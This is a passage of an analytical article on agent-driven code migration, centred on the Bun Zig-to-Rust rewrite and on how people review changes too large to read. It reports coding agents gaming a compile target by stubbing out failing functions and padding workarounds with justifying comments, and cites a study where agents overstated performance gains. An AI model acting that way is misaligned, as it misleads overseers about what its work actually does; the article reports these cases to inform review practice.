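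These comparisons cover only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a machine-checked proof of equivalence covers every input. One method is to translate both versions into logical formulas, leave the input as an unknown and use a solver to look for an input that makes the outputs differ. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. For the renewal function, the solver would return a leap day. Once the agent had corrected the port, the solver would find that no such date exists. Some solvers also produce a proof of this that a separate, simpler program can check.

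Testing can sometimes do the same job if a program has few enough possible inputs to try them all, which is rare. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so trying every start date in one cycle shows whether the two versions of the renewal function always agree, as long as neither treats a particular year specially.

Proving the two systems equivalent requires an exact mathematical description of both languages and of everything the code calls, including libraries, files and the clock. *SWE Refactor Bench* argues that the established methods work only when the meanings of the two programs can be related, which isn't possible when a whole repository is rewritten in another language. This is a strong objection to proving a whole system equivalent, but a weaker one for a small function that only calculates a result. Agents in *SWE-Proof* already write formal specifications for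 their patches, so it may become practical to prove the most important calculations equivalent and test the rest.

If the formulas leave out running time, the proof would apply equally to a version 20,000 times slower.

### All at once or part by part

A team can translate the whole system and then switch to the new version, or replace one part at a time while the old and new parts run side by side. Ladybird's developers chose gradual replacement. They will keep working in C++ and port other parts of the browser over a long period.

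Mergify, which makes tools for managing pull requests, also ported its command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time. Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes the port, which took more than 40 pull requests before the last of the Python could be removed. Danjou can roughly follow Rust code but can't write it, so small changes with familiar behaviour were especially valuable.

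Danjou also answers Joel Spolsky, who argued in 2000 that companies should never rewrite software from scratch. Spolsky's reason was that old code contains many odd-looking fixes for problems customers once had, and a fresh start throws them away. Danjou agrees, but argues that a port keeps these fixes because it keeps the old behaviour and tests. However, if an agent drops a fix that no test covers while translating the code, the customer's old problem comes back.

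The main advantage of replacing a system part by part is that a new fault has few possible causes. If reports start to go wrong the day after the team replaces the report generator, the team knows to check the new generator first. It can also compare the new part with the old one, switch back if necessary, or stop halfway with a working system. However, the team has to write code that connects the two languages, and the new parts have to fit the old structure. For some pairs of languages, the connecting code may be harder to get right than the translation.

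Anthropic's guide argues for translating everything at once. Companies used to maintain two versions for months or years, and might end up with a replacement that did only 90% of what the original did. Agents can work on thousands of files in parallel, so other development needs to stop only briefly. They can also start again easily. Krieger ran the entire migration three times, using the first two results to improve the instructions and then discarding the code, and kept the third version.

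After release, a faulty rewrite may already have sent customers wrong invoices, and deleting the code won't correct them. The guide's suggestion that the worst outcome is now having to delete the new code and try again therefore holds only before release. An all-at-once change also introduces all its faults at the same time, and the tests may not reveal them. Bun's developers took this approach and found 19 regressions after the new version had landed, although it had passed the whole test suite.

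*CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a system of agents for migrating repositories. The system divides the work into milestones, each with a check that must pass before the next begins. After the last milestone, it compares the new repository with the old one and turns every gap into a new task. *CodeMeepo* contrasts this with *ReCodeAgent*, which translates a repository as a whole and has no such step.

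Teams can also translate everything at once but switch users over gradually, perhaps starting with requests that only read data. Switching back is harder once the new version has written data, because the old version may not be able to read it.

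## The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, coding agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) into Rust in 11 days. The result was merged on 14 May as a single change that added about a million lines.

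Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, partly to speed up work on its coding agent, Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, now works for Anthropic and did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the project. Anthropic owns the software and sells the model, so it has an interest in the project looking like a success.

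Bun moved away from Zig because of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to write the code that frees memory. If they forget, memory use keeps growing (a leak), and if the program frees memory too early or twice, it can crash. Bun is especially prone to these mistakes because its JavaScript engine manages some of the memory and Bun's own code manages the rest. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that could use memory after it has been freed, except in blocks marked `unsafe`.

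### From a porting guide to a passing build

Sumner wanted a mechanical port that kept Bun's architecture and data structures, with Rust code that read like translated Zig. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conversation as a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the guide's length as 600 lines and quotes some of its rules. One rule required a note wherever an agent had rearranged code to satisfy the Rust compiler, so that a reviewer comparing the two versions wouldn't be confused.

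Rust programmers often have to state how long a reference to a piece of memory stays valid, which is called its lifetime. The Zig code didn't record this, so agents traced the fields of Bun's data structures through the program, proposed lifetimes for them and listed them in a table. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside study of the pull request, counted 2,253 rows, each citing evidence from the Zig code. An agent translating a file looked up the rows for that file, so two agents couldn't reach different answers about the same field. Sumner read over both documents before the translation began.

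The trial run covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it adversarially, working in separate sessions with the sole task of finding reasons why the code was wrong. The reviewers compared the code with the Zig original, the guide and the table, and a fourth agent applied their corrections. Sumner kept this arrangement for the rest of the project.

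Within two minutes of starting on all the files, the agents were undoing one another's work. They shared one copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded every edit not yet committed (saved to the project's history). Sumner banned those commands and split the work between four copies, with 16 agents in each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers checked each piece before an agent committed it, but none of the code worked yet.

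The reviewers caught faults before the merge. In one case, during later work on the Windows version, the new code passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust freed the pipe's memory as soon as that block of code ended, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code still compiled. Sumner reports that the reviewer who caught this had seen only the diff, not the author's reasoning.

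Compiling the whole program produced about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' list of work. A script ran the compiler on one crate at a time (a crate is a separately compiled part of a Rust program) and saved the errors, grouped by file. Agents fixed the errors, and reviewers checked the fixes.

The agents had been told to make every crate compile, and they soon began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's work. They also added long comments defending their workarounds. Each stub shortened the list of errors without bringing the port closer to working. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers: if a workaround needs a paragraph to justify it, reject it and fix the code. According to Sumner, the stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours.

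The first version that compiled crashed on startup. Agents repaired one command after another until Bun could run its own tests, then worked through the failing tests in batches. In the first full CI run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were failing, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux. The tests took almost a day longer to pass on Windows. Gergely estimates that agents wrote the code in about two days and spent about five getting the tests to pass.

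The model's work up to the merge would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, working on nothing else.

### The evidence at the merge

Sumner's main evidence is Bun's existing TypeScript test suite. These are the totals for the merged version.

| | Linux (Debian 13, x64) | macOS 14 (arm64) | Windows 2019 (x64) |
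|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | 4,174 | 4,175 | 4,173 |
| Tests | 60,624 | 58,850 | 57,337 |
| Assertions run | 1,386,826 | 1,259,953 | 1,007,544 |

The last row counts every time an assertion ran, so one assertion inside a loop may count many times. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, and that a manual check confirmed the tests were running.

According to heise's *AI Porting*, a news report from May, critics complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, since changing a test isn't deleting it. One such test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The Rust version used less stack and could read the file, so it failed the test. michaellady found that someone recalibrated tests of this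 kind in the last 48 hours before the merge. That seems reasonable because the program had improved, but an edit that hides a regression can look much the same.

Sumner describes checking that the reviewing agents caught real differences and enforced the two guides, and reading "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original, but doesn't say how much. In *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, Liu points out that two bots approved the pull request on GitHub when the one human reviewer had not yet responded. Liu adds that no person wrote a single line. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the commit history, attributes 88 commits to Sumner because they carry a Californian time zone. That is weak evidence that Sumner typed them, since an agent on Sumner's computer would record the same time zone. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, Sumner said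 when the change was merged that the team hadn't typed code for many months.

Nobody seems to have run the Zig and Rust versions side by side on the same inputs, which Ladybird's developers did for their port. In the workflow files that michaellady examined, agents relied on the test suite to decide whether the port was correct and didn't save the Zig version's output for comparison. Agents did read both versions to look for differences, and one audit listed 26, four of them serious. The team deleted this audit and the porting documents from the repository just before the merge. Some of these details may be wrong, because michaellady worked partly from the reports of five AI research agents and had to correct a false claim in an earlier version of the write-up.

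Published accounts of the rewrite give different figures, mostly because they count different things. For example, Danjou's *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days* measures the project's duration from when Sumner first discussed the port in public.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% of tests passing | Linux on x64 processors, 9 May | Anderson, quoting Sumner |
| 100% of tests passing | All platforms, 14 May | Sumner |
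| 6,778 commits | The whole port | Sumner |
| 6,755 commits | The pull request as GitHub displayed it | Danjou |
| 6,502 commits | The port without merges | Sumner |
| 5,512 commits | The main line of the port's branch only | michaellady |
| 11 days | 3 May to the merge | Sumner |
| 9 days | First public discussion to the merge | Danjou |
| 6 days | Opening of the pull request to the merge | Liu |

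*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 276 merges, which are commits that join two lines of work. This equals the difference between 6,778 and 6,502. The gap of 23 between Sumner's total and GitHub's remains unexplained. Bun's main history combines all of these commits into a single commit for the rewrite.

### Two of the 19 regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

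One of them affected hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its source files. Simplified, the two versions of the faulty line were:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

In both languages, the inner call adds a file to the list that the hot reloader watches and returns the file's position in that list. The outer part checks that the position is the expected one.

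In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it, and the file always joins the list. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into a check in debug builds, the ones programmers use during development. In release builds, which users receive, the program never evaluates the expression, so it doesn't add the file. Hot reloading therefore broke in release builds for some projects that used React, a library for building web pages, but still worked in debug builds.

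A test of this kind of hot reload could have caught the fault, but only if CI ran it on a release build. It would have been easier to search the new code for every `debug_assert!` containing a call that changes state, and to move each call out of the assertion. That search wouldn't have required anyone to think of the React case.

The second regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps long file names in a shared list, and when the list is full, it stores further names in overflow blocks. The Zig code made each block a quarter of the size of the main list, or 2,048 names. The Rust code made each block 64 names, described in a comment as a placeholder until a later phase of the port supplied the real value. Sumner gives the block sizes and the overall limits, and the other numbers in this table follow from them.

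| | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the main list | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Overflow blocks | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| Names in each block | 2,048 | 64 |
| Most names Bun could store | 8,394,752 | 270,272 |

Some real projects exceeded 270,272 names and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The code tried to use a 4,096th block, although the table had room for only 4,095. The Rust version stopped with an error before writing past the end of the table. The team had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without that safety check, so it would have overwritten other memory, but only in a project with more than eight million names.

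A search for unfinished code before the merge should have found the placeholder number. Loading 300,000 long file names into both versions would also have exposed the fault. The agents had a standard marker for postponed work, and michaellady found none left in the merged code. A search for that marker would have missed the placeholder, which was an ordinary number with a comment beside it. Sumner's rule about long comments probably came too late to help, since the comment seems to date from the first draft and the rule from the later work on compiler errors.

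Generated inputs could have caught some of the other regressions. For example, the Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust version crashed on it. Running both versions on files of every length from one to a hundred bytes would have shown the difference.

### Kelley's objection

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

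Kelley is right that the suite had missed a lot. By Sumner's count in July, the coming Rust release fixed 128 bugs still reproducible in the last Zig release. But Kelley overstates the case Sumner made. Sumner relied on adversarial review as well as tests, read some of the code, and wrote that a change this large was bound to cause regressions. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a reply to Kelley, cites that procedure to defend the port.

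Whether the objection succeeds depends on where a fault comes from.

| Fault | Zig version | Rust version | Are users worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong result that no test covers, translated faithfully | Present | Present | No |
| A forgotten clean-up that Rust now does automatically | Present | Gone | No, better off |
| The lost call inside `debug_assert!` | Absent | Present | Yes |
| The attempt to use a 4,096th block | Present, but almost out of reach | Present, and real projects reach it | Yes |

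Bugs carried over from the Zig version don't count against a faithful port. The test suite didn't catch them, but that is no reason to prefer the Zig code, which has the same bugs.

The objection is much stronger for new faults, because agents can break behaviour that the suite doesn't test without any test failing. The old bugs are a good guide to where those gaps are. Many of the recent ones involved memory errors that occurred when a user's JavaScript ran during one of Bun's own operations and changed something the operation was using. New mistakes of that kind could easily pass the suite too. Rust's compiler prevents some of them, but Anderson quotes Sumner as saying that problems that cross between JavaScript and Bun's own code remain the team's responsibility.

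The port introduced mistakes of this sort. When a Rust function has exclusive access to some data, the compiler assumes that nothing else will change it. JavaScript that runs partway through the function can break that assumption, and the program may then continue with an out-of-date value. According to michaellady, agents searched the port for this problem and found 277 suspicious places. They examined the compiled machine code and confirmed that 23 of these went wrong. The team fixed 22 before the merge and missed one. The test suite might have caught some of the 23, but the team evidently didn't trust it to find them.

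The counts of 128 old bugs fixed and 19 new ones aren't comparable, so they don't show that the port was a clear gain, though it may have been. The 128 include fixes that developers made after the translation, some of which might have been possible in Zig. The 19 are only those noticed while the Rust version was still in preview. Sumner also doesn't say how serious the bugs in either group were.

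The test results are good evidence that the port preserved most of the behavior that the suite tests. For everything else, users have to rely on the reviewing agents, the Rust compiler and whatever Sumner read. Gergely, who is much more positive about the project than Kelley, also thinks repeating it would require an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well.

### After the merge

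michaellady counted 22 further commits in the first two days. Fifteen were housekeeping and five repaired defects. Another dealt with 36 security problems, though it isn't clear how many the port had introduced. According to its description, the team dropped three automated fixes because one caused a new memory error, one kept a reference to memory for too long, and one didn't fix the problem it targeted.

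At about the same time, someone reported that Bun's supposedly safe Rust code could use memory that was no longer valid. According to the summary in *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), one function discarded the information about how long a piece of text would remain valid. The proposed fix was to mark the function `unsafe`, which makes callers responsible for using it correctly. That label describes the function more accurately but doesn't by itself make the callers' code correct.

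A week after the merge, Bun's AI-produced *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimates that about 9,300 could be replaced with safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay, largely because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. In July there were still around 13,000, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number as a sign that the rewrite hasn't delivered the memory safety that justified it. That seems too harsh, since the Rust compiler now checks more than 95% of the code for memory safety and the Zig compiler checked none of it. Still, a mistake inside an `unsafe` block can cause a failure in the safe code around it, so the protection is weaker than the percentage suggests.

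The team also began to fuzz every parser in Bun around the clock, using a tool that favours inputs that reach new parts of the code. When the fuzzer finds a fault, it passes the input to Claude, which opens a pull request that reproduces and fixes the fault, and people review it. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests. Sumner says the team already fuzzed other parts of Bun before the rewrite. Kelley disputes this, recalling that the team said on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. They may be talking about different periods.

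Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, two months before its general release. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner reports that Claude Code started up 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is a serious test because so many people run Claude Code, but it covers only the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

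Everyone else waited longer. Sumner announced version 1.4 for 7 July, and Piirainen lists several more dates that passed without a release. Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the last Zig version. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total goes back to version 1.3.0 and so includes work unrelated to the port. Willison noticed that the release notes played down the rewrite.

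Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) reported fixes for another 202 issues on 4 September, and Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reported fixes for 166 on 10 October. Neither total shows how many of the faults came from the port.

Having the rewrite as a single commit on the main branch makes regressions harder to trace. Developers normally find the commit that caused a fault by testing versions from the project's history, halving the range each time. Danjou explains that this search now stops at the million-line commit, and that undoing it would remove the entire rewrite. Danjou's company sells a tool for splitting up large changes, but the point still holds. The original branch still has the separate commits, but agents made half of them within nine seconds of the previous one and often without compiling, so many of those versions probably don't run.

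Agents have kept proposing changes faster than the team can handle them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Shortly before version 1.4 came out, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. An open pull request isn't necessarily a known fault, and some may be duplicates or unneeded improvements, but somebody has to decide which ones matter.

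Lockwood also questions the price of the rewrite. The $165,000 covers the model's work before the merge but excludes staff, CI and all later costs. Lockwood suggests the true figure may be approaching $800,000, but that estimate relies on a guess of $10,000 a day.

Some users have lost patience. Piirainen, who had moved all development work to Bun, complains of broken promises and doubts that the team was prepared for the problems that followed. Hulk in Public stopped using Bun because of how its team develops it, and has no objection to Zig or Rust (*I’ve Given Up on Bun*). These individual complaints don't show how many people have left.

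For a later port, the team did compare the old and new programs directly. Bun 1.4.3 includes a TypeScript type checker ported from Microsoft's. It passes all 51,210 official conformance checks, but Sumner writes that for such a complex program "conformance tests aren't enough". The team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, ran both checkers on them and required every error to match in file, line, column and error code.

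## How people can review a change too large to read

Sumner read part of Bun's port and relied on tests, the compiler and other agents for the rest. Anyone responsible for a change of that size will have to do something similar. Reviewers look for faults, decide whether the project wants the change, learn how the code works and take some responsibility for it. Not all of this requires reading every line.

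### What survives when nobody reads every line

DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, though most people would say the main purpose of review is to find them. That figure doesn't measure how useful finding defects is, since one comment about a serious defect may matter more than ten about naming. Tests and comparisons with an old version can do some of this work in place of a reviewer, because they cover far more cases than a reader can.

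Judging whether the project wants a change is the part of review least affected by the change's size. Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-first development, describes one form of this as a sanity check on whether the change does what the person who requested it intended. A reviewer can often answer that from a description, a design and a working copy of the program. Similarly, reviewers can decide whether a project should move to Rust without reading a million lines of code.

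Of the things review is meant to do, spreading knowledge suffers most. *Code Review as Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper on how reviewers think, cites a finding that information can reach up to 85% of the participating developers after an average of three reviews. If an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, the team has little knowledge to pass on. Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI coding, asks how the person on call will debug such code at two in the morning, and gives the OCaml maintainers' refusal of a 13,000-line AI-generated change as an example of the problem. A team can recover some of the knowledge by having each member study one part until they can explain it to the others. A port that keeps the old structure, as Bun's did, loses less knowledge because people who knew the old code can still find their way around.

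A project can name someone to answer for a change of any length, but this means little unless that person was free to refuse the change and can organise repairs if it goes wrong. When the change is too large to read, they can honestly vouch only for how it was checked. The pull request should therefore list which comparisons ran, which parts people read and which parts nobody read.

### How long reading takes

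AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, about a study at the network company Cisco, advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer faults per line in larger changes. Conley, writing about the same study, puts the threshold for reading speed at 400 lines an hour. These limits are rough, because the fault counts came from 300 of about 2,500 reviews and included every edit that a review prompted.

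Reading a million lines at 400 lines an hour takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. To read Bun's port in the 11 days that agents took to write it, 29 people would have had to read for eight hours every day. At two hours a day each, it would have taken 114 people.

Other sources give different review speeds. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured about 630 lines an hour in one project, which it calls high. At that speed, a million lines would still take about 1,600 hours. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) suggests 100 to 200 lines an hour for formal inspections, so a million lines would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

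The spreadsheet paper also collects older measurements of what inspectors miss when they hurry. The first two columns below come from a 1991 study by Russell, and the third is the first multiplied by the second.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found, as a share of lines read | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

In one study, inspectors found about six errors an hour at every reading speed. In 100 hours, they would find roughly 600 errors whether they read 15,000 lines slowly or skimmed 75,000. If that rate holds, skimming an entire change gains little, and it is better to read slowly where an error would do the most harm. The study is old, however, and inspectors may have slowed down because the code was bad. Another study in the collection shows a less regular pattern.

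### Splitting the change

In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), reviewers read small changes, of up to six files and 176 lines, from top to bottom. With larger changes, they started with the difficult parts or divided the change into chunks. The author of a change can usually divide it better than a reviewer can, because the author knows which edits belong together.

Suppose a calendar program keeps one table of month lengths for its date parser and another for billing. An agent has to replace both with shared code and make the parser accept 29 February. Instead of one large diff, it can submit a sequence of small changes, each building on the one before:

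1. Add a function that returns the length of a given month in a given year. For now it returns 28 for every February, as the old tables do.
2. Make the parser use the function.
3. Make billing use the function.
4. Return 29 for February in leap years.
5. Delete the old tables.

Only step 4 changes behaviour. Its diff is a few lines long, and a reviewer who has just approved step 3 knows that the change will affect invoices as well as the parser. Each step must pass the tests by itself, so the first three can be merged while people argue about the fourth. If a reviewer asks for changes to step 1, the agent has to update all the later steps. This used to be tedious for human authors, but an agent can do it easily.

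Splitting a million-line change into pieces of 400 lines makes 2,500 pull requests, and the total amount of reading stays the same. But each piece is short enough to read carefully, several people can share the work, and they can see which pieces need the most attention. Cutting a finished diff into blocks of 400 lines brings few of these benefits, because a block may have no purpose of its own and may not build. Bun's agents translated all the files before the program compiled, so dividing the work into useful pieces would have required a different plan from the start.

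Maintainers can also limit how many changes they accept. Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This saves reviewers' time, but newcomers with good changes have to earn that trust some other way.

### Reviewing the script instead of its output

Many large diffs are mostly mechanical. Renaming a function that 400 files call might change 4,000 lines, all in the same way. If the agent also alters a leap-year rule in one of those files, a reviewer who has seen several hundred identical edits will probably scroll past it. The mechanical edits should therefore go in one change and the edits that affect behaviour in another.

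For the mechanical change, the agent can write a script that makes the edits, and the reviewer can check the script:

1. Read the script, which may be only 50 lines long.
2. Run it on a clean copy of the old code.
3. Compare the result with the proposed change. If they are identical, the script made every edit.
4. If they differ, read the differences, which are the edits that somebody made by hand or with another tool.
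5. Read a few of the script's edits in unusual places, such as text messages and code that builds function names while running.

The last step matters because a script can repeat the same mistake throughout a change. A plain text replacement of `parse` with `parse_date` also turns `parse_time` into `parse_date_time`. The compiler will catch some of these mistakes, but not those in messages to users.

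This works because a script makes the same edits every time, which an agent following written instructions may not do. Reviewers can read Bun's porting guide to learn what agents had to do, but they have to read the code to find out whether the agents did it. The guide is still worth reading closely, since a bad rule can cause the same fault in hundreds of files. If a guide had a rule to translate Zig's `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, one reviewer who knew both languages could correct it and prevent every fault like the one that broke hot reloading. Agents should write scripts for whatever parts of the job they can, so that people have less code to check directly.

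### Reading the riskiest parts first

When reviewers can read only part of a change, they can rank its files by how much harm a fault would do and how likely the tests are to miss it, then read down the list until they run out of time. Osmani recommends that a person consider how an attacker might misuse any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, and also run a security tool on it. Code that writes permanent data also belongs near the top, because undoing the change won't restore data the code has overwritten.

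The list of code to read can be short even if the change is huge. In July, `unsafe` blocks covered about 27,000 lines of Bun's Rust code. Reading those at 400 lines an hour would take about 68 hours, less than 3% of the time needed for a million lines. A reviewer would also need to read some of the safe code around them, since mistakes in one can affect the other.

Some developers already use AI to focus their code reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. If the same model writes the code and ranks the changes, it may miss the same risks both times.

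People's rankings miss risky files too. Few reviewers would have put Bun's list of file names near the top, yet its placeholder block size stopped real projects from working. So it makes sense to keep some review time for files that nobody thought were risky.

### What a random sample can show

A random sample gives a limit on how many faulty files remain. Suppose a share *p* of the files is faulty. A file picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such files are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that probability to 5%:

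(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If more than about 3/*n* of the files were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* an upper bound on the fault rate at 95% confidence.

A change of a million lines in 2,188 files averages about 457 lines per file. If a reviewer reads 100 of those files, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of the files, or about 66, could still be faulty. The exact bound is 63, because the reviewer can't draw the same file twice.

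| Files read, all sound | Reading time at 400 lines an hour | Share that may be faulty | Files that may be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 hours | 10% | 219 |
| 100 | 114 hours | 3% | 66 |
| 300 | 343 hours | 1% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1,143 hours | 0.3% | 7 |

Sampling is good at finding widespread faults. If a bad translation rule has spoiled 5% of the files, a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. But sampling will probably miss a fault confined to one file, because each file has only a 4.6% chance of being in the sample.

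The bound unrealistically assumes that the reader misses nothing. If the reader notices only half of the faulty files they read, the bound doubles to 6%, or about 131 files. A team can estimate how much its readers miss by secretly planting faults in some of the sampled files, as mutation testing does for a test suite, and removing them afterwards. Someone other than the agent also has to draw the sample, because the agent's selection isn't random. A fault that arises only when two files interact may not be visible in either one.

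If the sample contains a faulty file, the team should look for the same mistake everywhere, correct the rule that caused it and then read a fresh sample. Repairing only that file isn't enough, because one faulty file in a sample of 100 means that up to about 4.7% of all the changed files may be faulty.

Reviewers can read all the high-risk files first and sample from the rest. The sampling bound then applies only to the rest.

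### When output doubles

The most detailed evidence of how this pressure affects human review comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they reached that target in the tenth month.

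| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Together, the growth in volume and the fall in human review imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review.

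The measurements by He and colleagues showed no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After AI-written changes were merged, their authors opened more bug fixes but also more new features, so they weren't spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

The study has limits, most of which He and colleagues acknowledge. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often than risky ones. The setting was also unusually favourable, with no limits on spending and many new repositories. The median pull request was still small after growing from 35 to 61 lines, so the flat revert rate is weak evidence about changes of a million lines.

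### What a revert rate leaves out

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to one change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, and the revert rate could fall for that reason alone. Large changes are also harder to undo because later work soon depends on them. Bun's rewrite had 19 known regressions by July, but it would count as one change with no revert.

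The number of reverts can also rise while their share of pull requests falls. At He and colleagues' company, reverts per developer had risen to about 1.4 times their level before AI adoption by April 2026, but the share fell because all pull requests per developer had risen to 1.8 times.

A revert rate misses poor changes that nobody has a reason to undo. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes in which coding agents claimed to have made software faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower, and three more fell short of what the agent had claimed. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. A change that leaves a program no faster rarely causes an outage, so it may stay for years and make the code harder to understand. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change.

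Comparing agents by revert rate has similar problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 by five commercial coding agents and a comparison group of people. Projects reverted 14.5% of the pull requests by Devin, one of the agents, and 11.5% of those by people. For another agent, the odds of a revert were half those for people. These differences may reflect the agents' skill, but people may also have given them different kinds of work. All of these agents have since changed a great deal.

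Maintainers who want to know whether lighter review is doing harm also need other measures. They could count the faults users report, trace a sample of them to the changes that introduced them, and record whether anyone had read those changes. Every few months, they could also ask developers to explain code that was merged without human review, to test whether knowledge of the code is still spreading among them.

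### More code, longer queues

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted coding agents at different times. It covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Agents increased lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of issues that firms resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program, didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues don't seem to have become larger either.

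The delay arose at least partly in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, citing the paper, reports that the average review lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days and comments per pull request rose by 35%, even though a larger share of employees were doing reviews. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that reviewers asked for changes in about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, while pull requests stayed about the same size.

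Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts are worse than people's, so adding reviewers addresses the wrong problem. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have become stricter. In an interview for the study, a junior engineer said that after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required a senior colleague to approve such code. The data can't fully separate the two explanations. They also end in March 2026, before the current agents were released, and cover only Jellyfish's customers.

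These results are more consistent with He and colleagues' findings than they first appear. Reviewers at the 718 firms sent more work back and the queues grew, while the single company kept its queue moving by letting more changes through without human comment. Even there, the careful reviews never returned to their earlier speed. Requiring people to review every change doesn't add reviewers, so a firm that adopts this rule should expect longer waits, quicker approvals or fewer changes.

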